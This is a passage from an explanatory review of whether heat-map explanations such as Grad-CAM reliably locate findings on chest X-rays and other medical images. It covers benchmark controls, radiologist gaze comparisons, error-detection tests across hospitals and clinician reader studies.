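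The relationship did not hold as well on real medical images. Viviano and colleagues built two tasks in which the disease label was correlated with the hospital or with the view of the X-ray, and changed that correlation between training and testing. The mask-based methods still improved performance under the shift, but how much a model improved did not correspond strongly to how well its maps matched the experts' masks. They suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in a specific part of the image. That seems right to me, because a difference in exposure between two hospitals affects the whole X-ray and no outline could mark it.

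In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested a training method that uses no masks. It rewards a network for consistent Grad-CAM maps, meaning that flipping or cropping an image should flip or crop its map in the same way. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this reward to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They split the data into five folds and kept each patient's slices in a single fold.

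| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows measure faithfulness by restoring or removing parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. The maps moved towards the tumours, while one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in the faithfulness scores were no larger than the variation between folds, so the experiment is better evidence that faithfulness did not clearly improve than that it declined. It also covers only one dataset, one network design and one random seed.

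Both networks correctly classified more than 94% of the dataset's pituitary tumours, yet the peak of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had shown that one can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. The maps may have missed the tumours because the networks relied on those cues instead.

### How much of a score comes from typical anatomy?

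Arun and colleagues had already compared heat maps with a single picture, made by averaging all the outlines in their training and validation data, that they used for every patient. For pneumothorax, this average picture scored 0.142 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different. For pneumonia, the average picture scored 0.465, higher than every heat-map method except XRAI. A network trained directly on the outlines or boxes did better than any heat map for both conditions.

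Qiu's position controls apply the same idea more strictly, because they also account for the size of the predicted region. Qiu keeps the part of each heat map above half its range and draws a box around the largest connected piece. Three control boxes have the same width and height: one shifted from the original position, one placed at random, and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the heat map has to outperform the best control. A box counts as correct if at least a tenth of its area overlaps the reference box or, in a second version, if the IoU is at least 0.1.

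On CheXlocalize, with 2,744 reference boxes on 584 X-rays, class activation maps were correct 65.3% of the time on average across findings, compared with 60.6% for their best controls. Grad-CAM was correct 59.8% of the time, slightly less than its own controls at 60.6%. Qiu then counted the findings on which each method beat its controls in all three training runs, after correcting for multiple tests. The totals differ because Qiu dropped findings that a control box already solved. PACE is Qiu's own method.

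| | Findings won, by share of predicted box | Findings won, by IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| PACE | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Benchmark radiologists | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Radiologists, with the two groups swapped | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The radiologists' results show that the controls can be beaten, but their lead is less secure than the count of 7 of 8 suggests. The benchmark radiologists drew smaller outlines than the reference radiologists, with a median of 68% of the area, and controls are weaker for smaller boxes. When Qiu treated the reference outlines as the predictions instead, the count fell to 4 of 8. The human comparison also includes only cases that both groups marked.

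A map with a low score can contain more information about a finding's location than one with a high score. In Qiu's results on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, a control box for class activation maps was correct on every enlarged heart, so a high score for cardiomegaly isn't evidence that the map responded to the patient. GPT-4's success on cardiomegaly with cells in the middle of the image supports the same conclusion. Grad-CAM located only 13% of lung nodules, but in each training run it located 7 to 10 that the control missed, and the control located none that Grad-CAM missed.

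Qiu trained single networks on smaller images than the 2022 study used and scored boxes instead of masks, so one can't subtract the control scores from the 2022 scores. Still, the controls make it likely that typical anatomy accounts for a good part of the 2022 scores.

PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. When box sizes were matched, PACE scored higher than class activation maps on CheXlocalize, by 7.5 percentage points at an IoU threshold of 0.25 and by 2.8 points at 0.5. Qiu calls this analysis exploratory because it used the reference boxes to match the sizes. With its settings unchanged from ChestX-ray14, PACE scored 5.6 points lower than class activation maps at a threshold of 0.1 and 4.2 points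 higher than Grad-CAM.

PACE was also the least faithful of the three, with a rank correlation of 0.139 in the covering experiment. This is expected, since half of its evidence comes from a network that played no part in the prediction. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the abnormal region and the class activation map for understanding the classifier.

### Are outlines the right thing to compare with?

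Eye tracking, like an outline, can record a radiologist's view of an X-ray. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays. They compared each radiologist's gaze with the average gaze of the other four, then made the same comparison for heat maps.

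The first comparison was nearly useless because a plain outline of the lungs and the area between them matched radiologists' gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did, with correlations of 0.637 and 0.632. Radiologists spend most of their time looking inside that outline. To correct for this centre bias, the team subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays. The radiologists then scored 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM maps 0.029, while the lung outline fell to −0.187. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists still scored higher than Grad-CAM, at 0.558 to 0.529.

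On one of two measures, some heat maps were as close to the radiologists' gaze as the radiologists were to each other. This agreement is weak, since both scores are barely above zero. The best maps came from a network with built-in attention gates, and they combined the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels equally, including findings that the network considered absent. Such a mixture may resemble a radiologist's search of the whole image, but it doesn't explain any single prediction.

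Gaze includes every place a radiologist checked and found normal, so it is a poor record of the evidence for a finding. Outlines are more specific, but they leave out clues elsewhere in the image. Arun and colleagues give the example of low lung volumes on an X-ray from a portable machine, which suggest a hospitalized patient and so make pneumonia more likely. The CheXlocalize radiologists recorded only where each finding was and were not asked what had convinced them it was there.

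## Can a heat map tell a doctor that the model is wrong?

Saporta and colleagues concluded in 2022 that heat maps were not reliable enough for doctors to use when validating a model's individual decisions. They worried that a doctor might take the highlighted area as support for a wrong prediction, which would encourage automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output against one's own judgement. They also worried that a misplaced map might make a doctor lose trust in a correct prediction.

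A heat map meant to protect doctors from a wrong model has to overcome automation bias, which can be strong in radiology even when the model's advice is only a category. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

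### Are maps safer when the model is confident?

Saporta and colleagues also suggested that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident. Their evidence was a Spearman rank correlation of 0.285 between the model's probability and the map's IoU, with all ten findings pooled. This correlation is weak, and part of it comes from the scoring method. The team set the mask to zero whenever the probability fell below a cut-off, and an empty mask has an IoU of 0 with any reference. If the classifier narrowly misses a pleural effusion, its map scores 0 even if it lies exactly on the fluid, and the case counts as evidence that low confidence goes with poor maps. The relationship held for only four of the ten findings when hit rate was used instead of IoU.

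Even a strong correlation would not be enough to help a doctor catch the model's confident mistakes, which are probably the most persuasive. To do that, a map would have to look different when the model is confident and wrong than when it is confident and right.

### A test at three hospital sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps look different when the model is wrong. They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. They then ran both networks on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 frontal X-rays from Stanford that come with the CheXlocalize outlines, and 3,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with one of 12 findings counted as a decision, which gave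 303,768 decisions per network.

A network flags a finding when its probability *p* exceeds a threshold *t*, which the team tuned at NIH. Confidence is the distance between the two on a log-odds scale:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false positives, depending on the network and the site. Some of the false positives at NIH are probably real findings that the labels missed, because software had extracted those labels from reports. The thresholds also transferred badly. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays for edema reasonably well (AUROC 0.83). So the networks made a different mix of errors at each site, and a warning about individual predictions would be most valuable in that situation.

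The test needed a measure of a map's plausibility that works without anyone knowing where the finding is. Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which compares how much of the map falls on the chest with how much of the image the chest occupies:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

Here *L(u)* is the map's value at pixel *u*, *Ω* is the whole image, and *R* is a region around the lungs and heart that a segmentation network draws on each X-ray. If *R* covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total value, *E* is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

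The maps located findings about as poorly as in 2022. On 520 findings that the CheXlocalize benchmark radiologists had also marked, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference for 57.5% with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The 2022 pipeline's mean hit rate was also 57.5%, but that figure weights ten findings equally, while this one pools cases from seven. The results are mixed on the suggestion about confidence. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's hit rate was higher for findings it flagged (68.7%) than for all annotated findings (54.1%). The transformer's was lower for findings it flagged (15.1%) than for all annotated findings (36.8%).

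Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues predicted that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and were not more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps were more concentrated overall at Stanford, while in Hanoi they were more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could therefore tell from the maps that its images had changed in some way, but not whether the predictions had become worse.

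They also expected correct flags to have higher enrichment than wrong ones, and enrichment to improve an error detector based on confidence. The detector was a logistic model that combined the margin *m* with the change in probability when the X-ray was mirrored. The team fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, then applied both versions unchanged elsewhere. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one.

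| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, confidence margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121, enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, change from adding enrichment to the detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, change from adding enrichment to the detector | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

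Enrichment was nearly useless for spotting wrong flags, and in Hanoi with DenseNet-121 it made the detector worse because the relationship between concentration and error reversed. At NIH, among flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, it was a sign that the flag was right. When the team refitted the detector on Hanoi cases, enrichment received a positive weight but still produced no clear improvement. For a detector calibrated at NIH, the confidence intervals rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

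Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. When each finding was considered separately, enrichment distinguished correct flags from wrong ones better than chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. The heat-map method doesn't seem to be responsible, because LIME and SHAP maps for DenseNet-121 shifted in the same direction between NIH and Hanoi.

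Chapagai and colleagues offer a simple reason for the overall failure. When a network is confident and wrong, its features contain strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies within the chest, as it would if the finding were real. (For DenseNet-121, the map is in any case only a spatial rearrangement of the evidence behind the score.)

Low confidence was a better sign of a false flag than low enrichment, though still a modest one. Discarding the less confident half of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while discarding the half with the lowest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting flags by enrichment slightly raised the share of false ones.

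Missed findings were a partial exception. Their maps were more concentrated on the chest than maps for findings that were truly absent, as one would expect of near misses. After refitting on local cases, adding enrichment improved detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think those X-rays would be better used for re-tuning thresholds and confidence scores.

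Enrichment only roughly approximates what a doctor sees. For more than 97% of DenseNet-121's flags, the map was more concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, so there were few obvious failures to catch. A radiologist might be suspicious of a pleural effusion map that marks the top of the lung, where free fluid rarely collects in an upright patient, but enrichment gives that map full credit. Chapagai and colleagues ran no reader study, so their results are evidence against an automatic check of this kind but don't show what a trained person could notice.

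There is some evidence from colonoscopy that a heat map's position can help show whether a model is right. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* compared four algorithms that classify polyps, and all four were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp. But measuring coverage requires knowing where the polyp is. An endoscopist can usually see the polyp and wants to know its type, whereas a doctor checking an X-ray for a small pneumothorax may be unsure whether there is one.

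### What clinicians do with the maps

The largest experiment with clinicians is a randomized study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The first two cases came without AI, and the ninth, according to MDedge, came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The other six came with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw heat maps.

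The biased models were a fair test of whether doctors can use heat maps to detect errors, because the maps plainly showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector, and its heat maps marked bones outside the lungs.

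Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 with heat maps. The maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A real benefit is possible, but even the top of that interval is well short of the 11.3 points lost.

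*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. But clinicians without heat maps did slightly worse, so the result doesn't support that reading. Jabbour's own account is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Few hospital physicians have learned to read a coloured patch over the collarbone as a sign that a model is estimating age.

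Radiologists might do better, but there is little evidence. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) asked one experienced radiologist and two residents to read 160 X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. The readers first saw each X-ray with a vision transformer's prediction, then with a saliency map added. Most maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method based on the transformer's attention, the weights that set how much information each image patch takes from the others. Ten were artificial maps based on the true outline of the pneumothorax, and ten were random.

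Adding the map raised sensitivity from 64% to 65%, or from 211 to 216 detections out of 330, and left specificity at 84%. Grad-CAM maps made no difference, and the attention-based ones added three detections in 135. Wollek and colleagues also report the results without the model's mistakes, so subtraction gives the results for the X-rays that the model got wrong. The model missed 40 pneumothoraces, which gave the three readers 120 chances to catch one. They caught 49 before seeing the map and 51 afterwards. When the model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there, they rejected it 70 times out of 90, both before and after. Three readers are too few to settle the question, but these results show almost no sign of maps exposing errors.

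The readers nevertheless rated 47% of the attention-based maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps useful. Other studies show a similar gap between what doctors think of maps and what the maps do for accuracy. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study, radiologists called the heat map one of the most essential features of a chest X-ray tool. One said that it "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven imaging studies and found that four linked explanations to greater trust. Trust helps only if it rises more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but in Chapagai and colleagues' data, the maps for wrong flags were usually as plausible as those for correct ones.

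Reader studies from the past two years haven't changed this conclusion. In the most favourable, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, they always saw the maps on the second reading, when people tend to be faster and more accurate anyway. The model was also unusually good at locating tumours, with a mean IoU of 0.72, so the study shows little about what happens when a map or a model is wrong.

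*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) looked at error detection more directly, in a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it didn't let them assess how the system got from the lesions to a stage. Heat maps on X-rays seem likely to have the same limitation. They can show that a model responded to a patch of lung, but not why it classified the patch as consolidation rather than collapse.

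Disagreement with a heat map is also too common to be a reliable sign that the model is wrong. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), specialist radiographers disagreed with the heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2% of the time.

Some developers now offer written reasoning instead of heat maps. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that radiologists preferred a model's full rationale to a bare list of findings, and that AI assistance cut the time spent on an abnormal X-ray from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. But in this small study, the radiologists' initial conclusions often matched the model's, so they had few chances to catch its errors.

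### One patient or many

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations of this kind can't assure a doctor about an individual patient. They accept that the techniques can broadly describe how a system behaves. But the doctor has no independent way to tell whether the explanation for a single decision is sensible, and has to rely on intuition. A bright patch on the lower lung might mean that the model detected fluid, a drainage tube, or some quirk of the image. The map doesn't show which, so the doctor fills in a reason, usually a medical one.

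Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they concede most of the point about images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so when a map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognized a kidney. Their counterexample comes from health records, where each input has a clear meaning. If a model's explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. They add that doctors routinely weigh conflicting test results and could treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. This is reasonable for glucose, but to use a heat map this way, a doctor needs some idea of how often a bad map accompanies a bad prediction, and Chapagai and colleagues found that this frequency varies between hospitals.

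In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it is being used on. Local testing and calibrated confidence can provide some of this information without a heat map.

The case for heat maps is much stronger when they are used to answer questions about the model rather than the patient. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a post by John Zech, shows how to begin such an audit by gathering X-rays that share a diagnosis, such as an enlarged heart, and looking at which parts of them contributed most to the network's predictions. An odd feature that recurs across many maps suggests that the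 network is using a shortcut, though a single odd map could be noise.

Wollek and colleagues found from heat maps that a model was relying on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. On some X-rays, both of their map methods marked a tube instead of the pneumothorax. The readers' accuracy barely changed with the maps, but they said afterwards that the maps had helped them understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its reliance on tubes. The same kind of audit would probably have exposed Jabbour's biased models. A developer who looked at a hundred of their maps would find the highlighted bones hard to miss, though a clinician who saw three among other cases could easily overlook them.

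An auditor can also follow up a suspicion with tests that a doctor at the bedside can't run. If the maps keep marking chest tubes, the auditor can compare the model's sensitivity on pneumothorax X-rays with and without a tube, or erase the tube and run the model again. The map then only has to suggest what to test, so a misleading map wastes some time rather than leading to a wrong diagnosis. Maps that show nothing suspicious are weaker evidence, because some shortcuts, such as a hospital's typical exposure, have no location to mark.
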